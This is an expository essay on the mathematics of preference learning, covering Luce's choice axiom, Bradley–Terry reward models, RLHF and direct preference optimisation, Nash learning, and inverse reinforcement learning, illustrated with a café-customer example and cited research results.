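In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from a condition on the choices themselves. As Rodríguez states it, the odds of choosing one option over another must not depend on what else is available. If Sam is twice as likely to choose a pastry as soup when the café offers only those two, that ratio must stay the same when the café adds fruit.

The formula follows if Sam has some chance of choosing each option. We can give soup a weight of 1 and every other option a weight equal to the odds of choosing it over soup. Since these odds are the same on every menu, the probabilities on any menu are proportional to the weights. The probabilities add up to 1, so each one is the option's weight divided by the sum of the weights on that menu. Every weight is positive, so it can be written as exp(β × U).

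Luce's axiom covers every possible menu, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that most experiments and surveys cannot collect that much data. For choices between pairs, a simpler condition called the product rule, which requires odds to multiply, is enough. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 7/3 and 4, so the odds of A over C must be 28/3, or about 90%.

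Tversky's first student clearly violates the product rule. The student's odds of choosing each gamble over its neighbour multiply to about 385 to 1, so under the rule the student should have chosen the first gamble over the last more than 99% of the time, but did so 3 times in 20. Random error of this kind cannot explain such a large difference, so evidence can still count against the ranking premise even when noise is added.

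With only two options, however, the model can fit any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 100% with some gap in utility, so no record of whether Sam bought a pastry could count against it. As long as β is positive, the model also ranks the more frequent choice higher. It therefore assumes, before any data are examined, that Sam is not usually giving in to temptation.

### How strongly does Sam prefer pastries?

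When there are two options, the Boltzmann formula makes the odds of choosing one over the other equal to exp(β × the gap in utility). If Sam's true rate of buying is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, so β times the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Sam may care quite a lot about pastries and choose carelessly (a gap of 0.85 with β at 1), or care a little and choose carefully (a gap of about 0.17 with β at 5). Observing more mornings would give a better estimate of the product, but would not help the assistant separate the strength of Sam's preference from Sam's reliability.

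This often does no harm, because β cancels out when the assistant compares one of Sam's preferences with another. Suppose a 50-cent discount raises Sam's rate from 70% to 80%. The log odds rise by 0.54, or about 1.08 per dollar. The log odds of 0.85 at 70% are therefore worth about 79 cents, so a price rise of that size should make Sam equally likely to buy or not. This estimate assumes that each extra cent matters equally to Sam, but it is the same whether β is 1 or 5.

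The problem returns when the assistant compares people or situations. A colleague who also buys pastries on 70% of days has the same gap as Sam only if both are equally reliable. If Sam chose pastries 70% of the time at the counter and 90% of the time when ordering from home, Sam might like them more at home, or the preference might be constant and β about 2.6 times as high because home is quieter. The data can show how either the preference or the reliability changed only if the other is assumed to stay fixed.

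### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960. *Debreu's choice model* describes a version of his objection in which travellers choose between a car and a blue bus, and then an otherwise identical red bus becomes available. The share of travellers who drive should stay the same, and the red bus should take half of the blue bus's passengers.

If half the travellers drove at first, the shares should become 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. But Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the formula predicts a third for each option. It therefore implies that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus just because some buses were repainted.

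The same thing happens if Sam's café puts identical pastries in two baskets. The weights are 7 for each basket and 3 for buying nothing, so the predicted chance that Sam buys a pastry rises from 70% to 14/17, or 82%, and would keep rising with each added basket.

McFadden's derivation shows where the error comes from. It assumes the disturbances are independent, but anything that makes a traveller dislike the red bus on a given day, such as a long walk to the stop in the rain, also counts against the blue one. Economists can fix this by allowing the disturbances of similar options to be correlated, but they must first decide which options are similar. They can't tell from two columns of numbers headed "red bus" and "blue bus" that travellers don't care about the colour.

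### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually ask annotators to compare two responses at a time. For two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The probability that an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b* is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*)))), where r is the score of a response. This version omits β because developers cannot separate it from the scale of the scores. A score gap of 1 means annotators choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

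The reward model trained on these comparisons is a neural network, usually a modified language model, that assigns a score to a response, given its prompt. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. This is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the preferred response scored 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

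This procedure only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt would change nothing. The reward model also scores responses that no annotator has seen, which is its purpose, since the language model will write many new responses during the next stage of training.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective for that stage as the average score minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from a reference version of itself. The divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score.

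This second exponential can greatly exaggerate the annotators' preferences. If annotators prefer one response to another 70% of the time, and the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the score gap is the same 0.85 as for Sam. With τ at 1, the trained model produces the preferred response 70% of the time. With τ at 0.1, the odds are 7/3 to the power of 10, about 4,800 to 1, so users will almost never see the other response. This is a good result if the 30% of choices favoring that response were errors, but if they came from people with different needs, training has almost eliminated the answer those people wanted.

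Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids training a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to work out a response's score from how much more likely that policy makes the response than the reference model did. The score equals τ × ln(new probability / reference probability) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss because both responses answer the same prompt, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

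The loss function still contains the ordering assumption, because each response still has a single score. That score is now a ratio of probabilities in the language model instead of the output of a second network. Doubting that annotators share a ranking is therefore not a reason to prefer this method.

### Three annotators in a circle

Three annotators are enough to produce the cycle of two-to-one majorities that Dong and colleagues describe. The first ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3; the second ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the third ranks them 3, 1, 2.

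The reward model that best fits these data gives all three responses the same score, because each wins one comparison by two to one and loses another by the same margin. It therefore predicts that each comparison will go either way with a probability of 1/2. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicted the correct probability of 2/3. A developer who saw the equal scores might conclude that the annotators were indifferent or had guessed, although each had a strict ranking.

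Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, a set of scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no such cycle. This applies to any method that gives each response a single score, whether or not it uses the Bradley–Terry formula. They also estimated that, with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing annotators among the six rankings produce a cycle. If annotators draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions that Liu and colleagues call the Luce model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

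This second result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the Luce model, each response has a weight, and the chance that an annotator ranks one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the weights differ, the majorities in a large enough panel will rank the responses by weight, so they will contain no cycle. The cycles come from small panels, in which chance can reverse a close majority. They are a good reason not to trust three annotators with hundreds of similar responses, but they are not evidence that large populations have cyclic preferences. That evidence would have to come from real annotators, and the answer probably depends on the topic, since people have little to disagree about when they compare a correct proof with a wrong one.

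### Disagreement as hidden context

Annotators' answers can distort a reward model even when their preferences contain no cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is not an input to the reward model. This might be who the annotator is, the day of the week, or which instructions the developer gave.

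They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. The result assumes unlimited data in which annotators compare every pair equally often. It holds because, at the best fit with no added penalty, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

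Under this rule, the ranking of two responses depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. On average, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 55%, so A gets the higher score. If the developer then adds an exact copy of C, the averages become 56.7% for A and 60% for B, so B gets the higher score even though no annotator has changed their mind. Language models often produce several nearly identical responses to a prompt, so the red-bus problem can easily arise in training data.

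The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 10, including it raises utility by an average of 1.2 units per user. But four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response without it about 1.39 higher.

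The fit does rank responses by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as ordinary carelessness might. The Pell Grant information is different because its value varies much more between users than the value of most advice does. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many there are. They also note that the average is not always the better guide, since a few people with extreme preferences can have a lot of influence on it.

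Annotators may also have a reason to lie. Suppose three annotators rank the responses B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and A wins 7. If the two who prefer A pretend to like B least, B wins only 6 and A comes first with 7. A paid contractor who sees a few random comparisons has little to gain from this, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's political answers might have more.

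Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the responses themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the disagreement even though the reward model was not given the annotators' instructions.

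They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time. Their best model did so 13.4% of the time when they judged each answer by the low end of its range, and it was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66.2% compared with 68.2%). When they used its average scores instead, the model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so the improvement depended on the cautious rule. That rule penalizes answers that divide annotators, which is sensible for instructions on making weapons but could also suppress the Pell Grant information.

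### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly preference training can serve its users on average. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that user's own utilities, between 0 and 1, and that developers fit a single model to everyone's comparisons. They describe the fitted scores as those of a "mythical user". A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves.

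Some of the loss occurs because each comparison limits how much a person's strength of feeling can count. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from any other, while the remaining 97.5% get 0 from that response and 0.01 from each of the others. A minority user chooses the special response over another 99.3% of the time, which is 49.3 percentage points above chance. A majority user chooses against it 51.2% of the time, or 1.2 points above chance. The minority user therefore has 100 times as much at stake but only about 40 times the effect on the results.

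There are 39 majority users for each minority user, so the two effects cancel and every comparison splits about 50–50. The special response has an average value of about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for the others, but a method that uses only one comparison from each user cannot identify it as better.

Gölz and colleagues show that the minimum distortion in this situation is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). It approaches 1, meaning no loss, as β approaches 0, and grows roughly in proportion to β when β is large. The worst case is therefore worse when annotators are more reliable. Someone who never makes a mistake picks their favourite however slightly they prefer it, so only the errors of less reliable people contain information about how much they care.

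The calculation by Gölz and colleagues depends on assuming that everyone's utilities are on a common scale and that everyone has the same β. Comparisons cannot support this assumption. If users differed in reliability, a careful person's mild preference would look the same as a careless person's strong one, as with Sam and the colleague.

They also found that ordinary preference training can do much worse than this minimum. If the language model may move any distance from its reference version, the worst-case distortion at a β of 5 is between about 2.5 and 6.4. If the developer limits how far the model may move, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when annotators mostly compare responses with one the language model rarely produces. The scores then reflect how each response does against that rare one, and may be badly wrong about the two responses the language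 model must choose between. These figures are worst cases and do not measure the performance of any deployed system, but they give developers a reason to collect comparisons between responses their model is likely to give.

### Training without a single ranking

A developer can also give up the assumption that one ranking explains the comparisons. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, in which a neural network estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, without giving either a score. These probabilities need not be transitive. The developer then treats training as a game between two language models, in which each does better when people prefer its responses to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its policy.

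When the three annotators' combined preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is to produce each response a third of the time. If a policy produced one response more often than the others, an opponent could gain an advantage by favoring the response that beats it. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning always achieves the minimum distortion in their model, with or without a limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point. The equilibrium policy must be preferred at least half the time against any permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility.

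But Nash learning protects minorities only when no response beats all the others by a majority. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties or a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium mixes several responses in exactly that case. In one of their examples, a response beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The trained model would always produce that response, although nearly half of the annotators preferred the rival in each comparison. Nash learning would also leave out the Pell Grant information, since 80% of users prefer not to see it.

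Mixing responses is not always what users need either. If disagreement comes from differences in income, a student is better served by a chatbot that asks about their circumstances than by one that mentions grants at random. Nash learning can represent disagreement but not its causes. In both papers, each annotator can still have a consistent ranking, so the method drops the assumption of ordered preferences for groups and leaves open whether it is true of any one person.

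### Answers that cost nothing

Economists argue that choices are informative because scarcity forces people to give something up, as when Sam may have to give up soup to buy a pastry. This argument doesn't apply to most preference data. An annotator who picks one response gives up nothing by rejecting the other, because the pay is the same and the result will probably affect someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences, which people report instead of acting on.

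Annotators pay nothing for the response they choose, so their answers, unlike purchases, do not depend on how much money they have. A developer can also ask about responses that nobody would pay for separately. But annotators also pay nothing for answering insincerely or carelessly, and an annotator who follows written instructions may be reporting which response fits the instructions rather than which one they would want. The fitted score then measures compliance with a guideline, and calling it a preference makes it look like evidence about what people value.

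Developers could make annotators ration their answers, for example by giving them a limited number of votes to spread over many comparisons. Someone who cared strongly about the Pell Grant could then put several votes on it, leaving fewer for other questions. This would recover some of the information about strength of preference that single comparisons lose, but developers would still have to decide whether everyone's votes should count equally.

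### Current use of the model

Research on alignment still relies heavily on this choice model in 2026. Rawat and Rust describe the Boltzmann formula as standard in work on sequential behaviour, and Smart and colleagues list Bradley–Terry models and direct preference optimisation among the main techniques for aligning language models. Neither work measures how much of current commercial models' training depends on preference comparisons. Smart and colleagues analysed papers only up to 2024, and research papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do.

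Smart and colleagues found that many researchers now use language models in place of human annotators, both to produce training data and to judge responses. If a language model picks the better of two responses and a developer fits one score per response to its choices, the developer is still using the same choice model, with the same assumptions, for a different kind of judge. By contrast, a program that checks whether code passes its tests provides a reward without comparing responses.

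The formula does not obviously fit language models better than it fits people. It implies strong stochastic transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (Luce's axiom), and language models violated both in the tests of their preferences. Before training on a judge's judgements, developers can measure how far the judge departs from the formula. They can ask it to choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C many times each, then compare the odds of it choosing A over C with the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

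## Inverse reinforcement learning: from behaviour to a reward function

Choosing between two gambles or two chatbot responses is a single decision, but many actions make sense only as part of a sequence. An observer who scored each of Sam's actions separately might wrongly conclude that Sam enjoys standing in queues. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act now for the sake of later rewards, and infers what rewards would make their actions worthwhile.

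### Sam's morning as a decision process

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

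Sam's morning has three states. In the street outside the café, Sam can join the queue, which leads to the counter, or walk on to work. At the counter, Sam can buy a pastry or leave without one. Both lead to work, where the process ends. Joining the queue has a reward of −0.1, buying a pastry has a reward of 1, and the other two actions have a reward of 0. The discount factor γ, which is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, is 0.9.

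We can find Sam's best policy by working backwards. At the counter, buying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, so being at the counter is worth 1. In the street, joining the queue is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 and walking on is worth 0, so Sam should join the queue and buy a pastry. This calculation uses Bellman's equation, in which the value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action.

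In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and usually γ, sees what Sam does, and has to find the rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a general template. The observer assumes that the behaviour solves a decision process with an unknown reward, guesses the reward, computes the best behaviour under that guess, and adjusts the guess until the computed behaviour is close to the observed behaviour. The observer therefore assumes from the start that a reward function exists, and only searches for the one that best fits the behaviour.

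### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem's first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed policy is optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it takes is worth at least as much as any alternative.

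Let *j*, *w*, *b* and *l* be the unknown rewards for joining the queue, walking on, buying and leaving. If Sam always joins the queue and buys, there are two conditions:

- *b* ≥ *l*
- *j* + 0.9*b* ≥ *w*

The original rewards meet both conditions, but so does a reward of 0 for everything, because then no action is worse than any other. A reward of 1 for every action also works, since Sam might be queueing to delay getting to work. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a grid world in which the reward depends on two weights. Knowing the whole policy shows only that the first weight is zero or negative and the second is at most 2.539 times the first. Weights of −1 and −3 fit, as do −1 and −300, and 0 and 0.

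To rule out the useless solutions, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy should be better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. As *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains, their method maximises the difference in value between the observed action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. The method also needs a limit on the rewards, because otherwise doubling them all would double the margin.

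In Sam's case the total margin is (*b* − *l*) + (*j* + 0.9*b* − *w*). Suppose each reward must lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of their absolute values. With λ at 0.5, the best solution gives 1 to both joining the queue and buying, and −1 to both walking on and leaving, so Sam appears to like queues as much as pastries. With λ at 1.5, buying gets 1 and everything else gets 0. With λ at 2, all four rewards are 0 again. Sam's behaviour is the same in each case, so the observer's conclusion about whether Sam likes queues depends entirely on the penalty.

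The margin itself is also a problem because it makes the forgone alternatives look as bad as possible, whereas someone may choose a pastry over soup without thinking soup much worse. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, connect this feature of the margin to the economic idea of opportunity cost. Rawat and Rust cite a related objection by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that real demonstrations are noisy and the observer's model always leaves out something the person cared about, so a demonstration need not clearly beat the alternatives. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a softer version in which each observed action should beat each alternative by one unit, but shortfalls are allowed with a penalty. This accommodates some mistakes, but the designer has to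 decide how large the penalty should be.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) noted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, staying in the middle lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features like these, with unknown weights.

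Under that assumption, a policy's value is the weighted sum of the expected discounted totals of its features, which Abbeel and Ng call its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good whatever the weights are. A system that matches the expert's feature expectations will do as well as the expert, even if it never learns what the expert was trying to achieve.

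Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights of limited size give the expert an advantage of more than a small number ε. A mixture of the listed policies, with one picked at random at the start of each run, then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm ends after a limited number of rounds, but acknowledged that the weights it finds may not be the expert's.

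Suppose Sam queues and buys a pastry on 70% of mornings and walks on otherwise. An assistant can match the frequency of both features, queueing and buying, by tossing a biased coin each morning. If only those two features matter, this is as good for Sam as Sam's own policy. But suppose Sam buys a pastry exactly on the 70% of mornings when Sam is hungry, and hunger isn't one of the features. The assistant would then buy an unwanted pastry on 21% of mornings and no pastry on another 21% when Sam was hungry. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is at most proportional to the part of the reward that the features miss, so the guarantee is useful only if that part is small.

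Feature matching also gives no reason to expect what Armstrong and Mindermann hope for, a system that drives better than the clumsy driver it learns from. Abbeel and Ng allow for an expert who tries to maximise the reward without quite succeeding, but they guarantee only that the system will do about as well as that expert.

### Probabilities over rewards

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer gives each possible reward function a prior probability, then updates these probabilities based on how likely the observed actions would be under each function. They calculated this likelihood by applying the Boltzmann formula to the values of the available actions. As Rawat and Rust explain, those values are calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on, so the method treats departures from the best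 action as errors.

Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses. Under the first, a pastry is worth 1 to Sam, and under the second it is worth 0. Queueing is worth −0.1 in both. With β at 1, the first hypothesis implies that Sam joins the queue 69% of the time and, once at the counter, buys 73% of the time. The second implies 48% and 50% respectively. If Sam joins the queue and buys on seven mornings and walks past on three, this record is about 40 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. An assistant that started with equal odds would be about 98% confident that Sam likes pastries.

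According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the margin solution is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. A designer who adopts that solution is therefore assuming that most things don't matter to the person. That may be sensible for Sam and queues, and the assumption is at least explicit in the Bayesian version. But if every action is as likely under one reward as under another, observing Sam can never change the odds between them from those set by the prior.

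### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues kept the requirement that a policy match the expert's feature totals, but chose the matching policy with the highest causal entropy, meaning the one whose actions are as random as the match allows. They did this to avoid assuming more structure in the behaviour than the data require.

The resulting policy follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of each state now takes future randomness into account. If Q is the value of an action, the value of a state is the natural logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, rather than the largest Q. The algorithm finds the weights by repeating a backward pass, a forward pass and a gradient step.

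Suppose the only feature is buying a pastry, with an unknown weight θ, and there is no penalty for queueing. The assistant's record shows purchases on 70% of mornings. A purchase happens one step after the street, so the observed discounted total is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The algorithm might start with θ at 0.

1. The backward pass computes values from the end of the morning to the start. The counter is worth ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69, so joining the queue is worth 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 and walking on is worth 0. The model therefore joins the queue 65% of the time and buys in half of those cases.
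2. The forward pass computes how much of each feature this policy produces. The discounted total of purchases is 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.29.
3. The gradient step changes θ in proportion to the difference between the observed and predicted totals, 0.63 − 0.29 = 0.34. Sam buys more pastries than the model predicted, so θ rises.

The totals match when θ is about 1.64. The model then predicts that Sam joins the queue on 84% of mornings and buys a pastry on 84% of those, so on about 14% of mornings Sam queues and leaves with nothing. An observer in the café could check this. If Sam never does it, the model needs another feature.

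In the first backward pass, the model joined the queue more often than not, even though all the rewards were zero. This happens because joining the queue leads to a second choice and walking on doesn't, and the formula assigns value to having a choice. In the maximum-entropy version, the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable, and it can get that bonus again at the counter.

### The economists' version

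Economists had already built nearly the same model and had a more natural explanation for this bonus. In 1987, John Rust extended McFadden's random utility model to sequences of choices, an approach economists call dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's model, McFadden's unseen disturbances recur at every step, and the person plans ahead knowing that more will come. On this account, Sam might join the queue because either buying or leaving may prove especially appealing at the counter.

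If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities and state values satisfy the same equations as in Ziebart's method. Rawat and Rust show that the two approaches are almost identical mathematically, although researchers developed them independently and for different purposes. Rawat and Rust also doubt that people care how random their own policies are, and prefer the economists' interpretation.

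Economists estimate rewards to predict what people will do under untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so a model that only summarised past purchases could not predict the effects of a much lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the fuel tax could make most Danes better off, increase revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

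Both fields assume reward maximisation rather than derive it from the data. Rawat and Rust define the shared goal as inferring people's preferences on the assumption that their choices maximise expected reward, given their beliefs. A good fit doesn't confirm that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability fits any policy perfectly, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. If Sam joins the queue on 70% of mornings, the rewards are ln(0.7) = −0.36 for joining and ln(0.3) = −1.20 for walking on. If the rewards at the counter are set the same way, the value of every state is 0, and the formula returns the probabilities we started with. This method would work equally well for someone who decided by rolling a die. To test the assumption, an observer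 has to restrict the possible rewards or see what the person does when circumstances change.

### Two rewards for the same behaviour

The logarithm is one member of a large family of rewards that produce identical behaviour. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described how to get from one to another, a technique they called potential-based reward shaping. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward *r* with

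r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where *s*′ is the next state and E is the expected value. Each step adds the discounted *h* of the state the person is about to enter, and the following step takes it away again. Over a whole sequence everything cancels except −*h* of the starting state, which no choice can affect. The best policy is therefore the same under both rewards, and so are the Boltzmann probabilities.

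We can apply this to Sam's original rewards by setting *h* to 1 at the counter and 0 in the street and at work.

| State and action | Leads to | Pastry reward | Queue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street: join the queue | Counter | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.8 |
| Street: walk on | Work | 0 | 0 |
| Counter: buy | Work | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Counter: leave | Work | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Under the pastry reward, Sam puts up with the queue to get a pastry. Under the queue reward, Sam enjoys joining the queue, gets nothing from the pastry and hates leaving without one. Both rewards give a total of 0.8 for joining and buying, −0.1 for joining and leaving, and 0 for walking on, so no record of ordinary mornings, however long, could distinguish them.

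Now suppose the queue is so long one morning that anyone who joins it will have to leave for work before being served. Joining is worth −0.1 under the pastry reward, so Sam should walk on, but it is still worth 0.8 under the queue reward. An assistant that had learned the queue reward would therefore advise Sam to join, even though Sam would not be served.

It is often unclear which reward is perverse in problems more realistic than the queue example, where the reward may seem obviously so. Shehab and colleagues describe an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or because it dislikes A. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car whose reward mixes up drivers' preferences with the behaviour of city traffic may do well in the city and fail on country roads.

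The ambiguity matters less if circumstances stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any two policies differ in value by the same amount under every reward in the family, as long as the transitions and discount factor are fixed. Some changes are also harmless. If the café raised its prices and the assistant knew how much the extra cost mattered to Sam, it could subtract that amount from buying in both columns, and both would give the same prediction. But the assistant needs to know what kind of change is coming to tell whether a reward is safe to use.

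### What removes the ambiguity

We can single out a reward by fixing the reward of one action in each state. If we set the rewards for walking on and leaving to 0, only the pastry reward fits, because the queue reward gives leaving −1. Economists often do this with an outside option, such as doing nothing. In a study of readers of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward of abandoning a story to zero. The fixed value is usually an assumption, and Rawat and Rust stress that if it is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. For example, leaving would not be worth 0 if Sam were embarrassed to leave the counter with nothing.

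Outside data can sometimes support such a stipulation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using historical records of patients' outcomes under standard care to fix the average reward in each medical state. Somebody still has to decide that the recorded outcomes count as reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity up to an added constant. For Sam, mornings with a hopeless queue could serve as the second environment. The Boltzmann formula with β at 1 predicts that Sam will join such a queue 48% of the time under the pastry reward and 69% of the time under the queue reward, so a few dozen of these mornings would give the assistant a fairly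 good idea which reward is right. This is the most empirical of the remedies, but it also assumes that Sam wants the same things in both environments. If hopeless queues put Sam in a bad mood, the comparison may mislead. New environments are more practical than new discount factors, because a designer can't easily change how much a person cares about the future.

Designers can also restrict the form of the reward. If only purchases can have a reward, the queue reward is impossible. Abbeel and Ng's list of features restricts the reward in this way, as does the margin method's preference for small rewards. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time and look for the reward with the fewest changes or the fewest underlying features. They justify this partly by Occam's razor and partly by noting that simple rewards are easier to interpret. They add that researchers do not generally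 agree on how to choose among rewards that fit.

Some restrictions have proved useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, an imitation method that did not separate the reward from the environment failed completely, while a method that did separate them produced a reward from which the ant learned to crawl. The proof for the second method requires that rewards depend only on the state and that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. Those assumptions are reasonable for a simulated ant that has to move forward, but the first does not hold for Sam, whose enjoyment depends on what Sam buys and not just on being at the counter.

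All these remedies also take the person's beliefs as known. Most methods assume what economists call rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the outcomes of their actions match the real probabilities. If Sam wrongly thought the hopeless queue was moving, Sam would join it under the pastry reward too. When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and inferred what they believed about their chances with different serves.

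Knowing the reward is not enough to predict behaviour in a new environment either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that chooses between two treatments, has correctly learned their effects, and is maximising an outcome the observer knows. If patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the system's choice depends on how it models the links between treatment, blood pressure and disease. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, everything observed so far is compatible with the system rating the second treatment anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

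### Taxi routes and Google Maps

Route choice suits inverse reinforcement learning well. A road map provides the states and actions, a turn nearly always leads where the driver expects, and the destination is often known, so the observer mainly has to estimate how drivers trade off time, distance and other road features.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the maximum-entropy method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths in held-out data. Barnes and colleagues (2024) have since applied the method on a much larger scale, using 110 million trips to fit a reward model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters that accounts for factors such as traffic, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, and report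 that it improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

These results are good evidence that a learned reward can be useful for navigation. They are weaker evidence that it represents what travellers want, because predicting held-out trips on the same roads cannot distinguish between rewards in the same family. Someone may also take the motorway every day only because they don't know about a quieter road.

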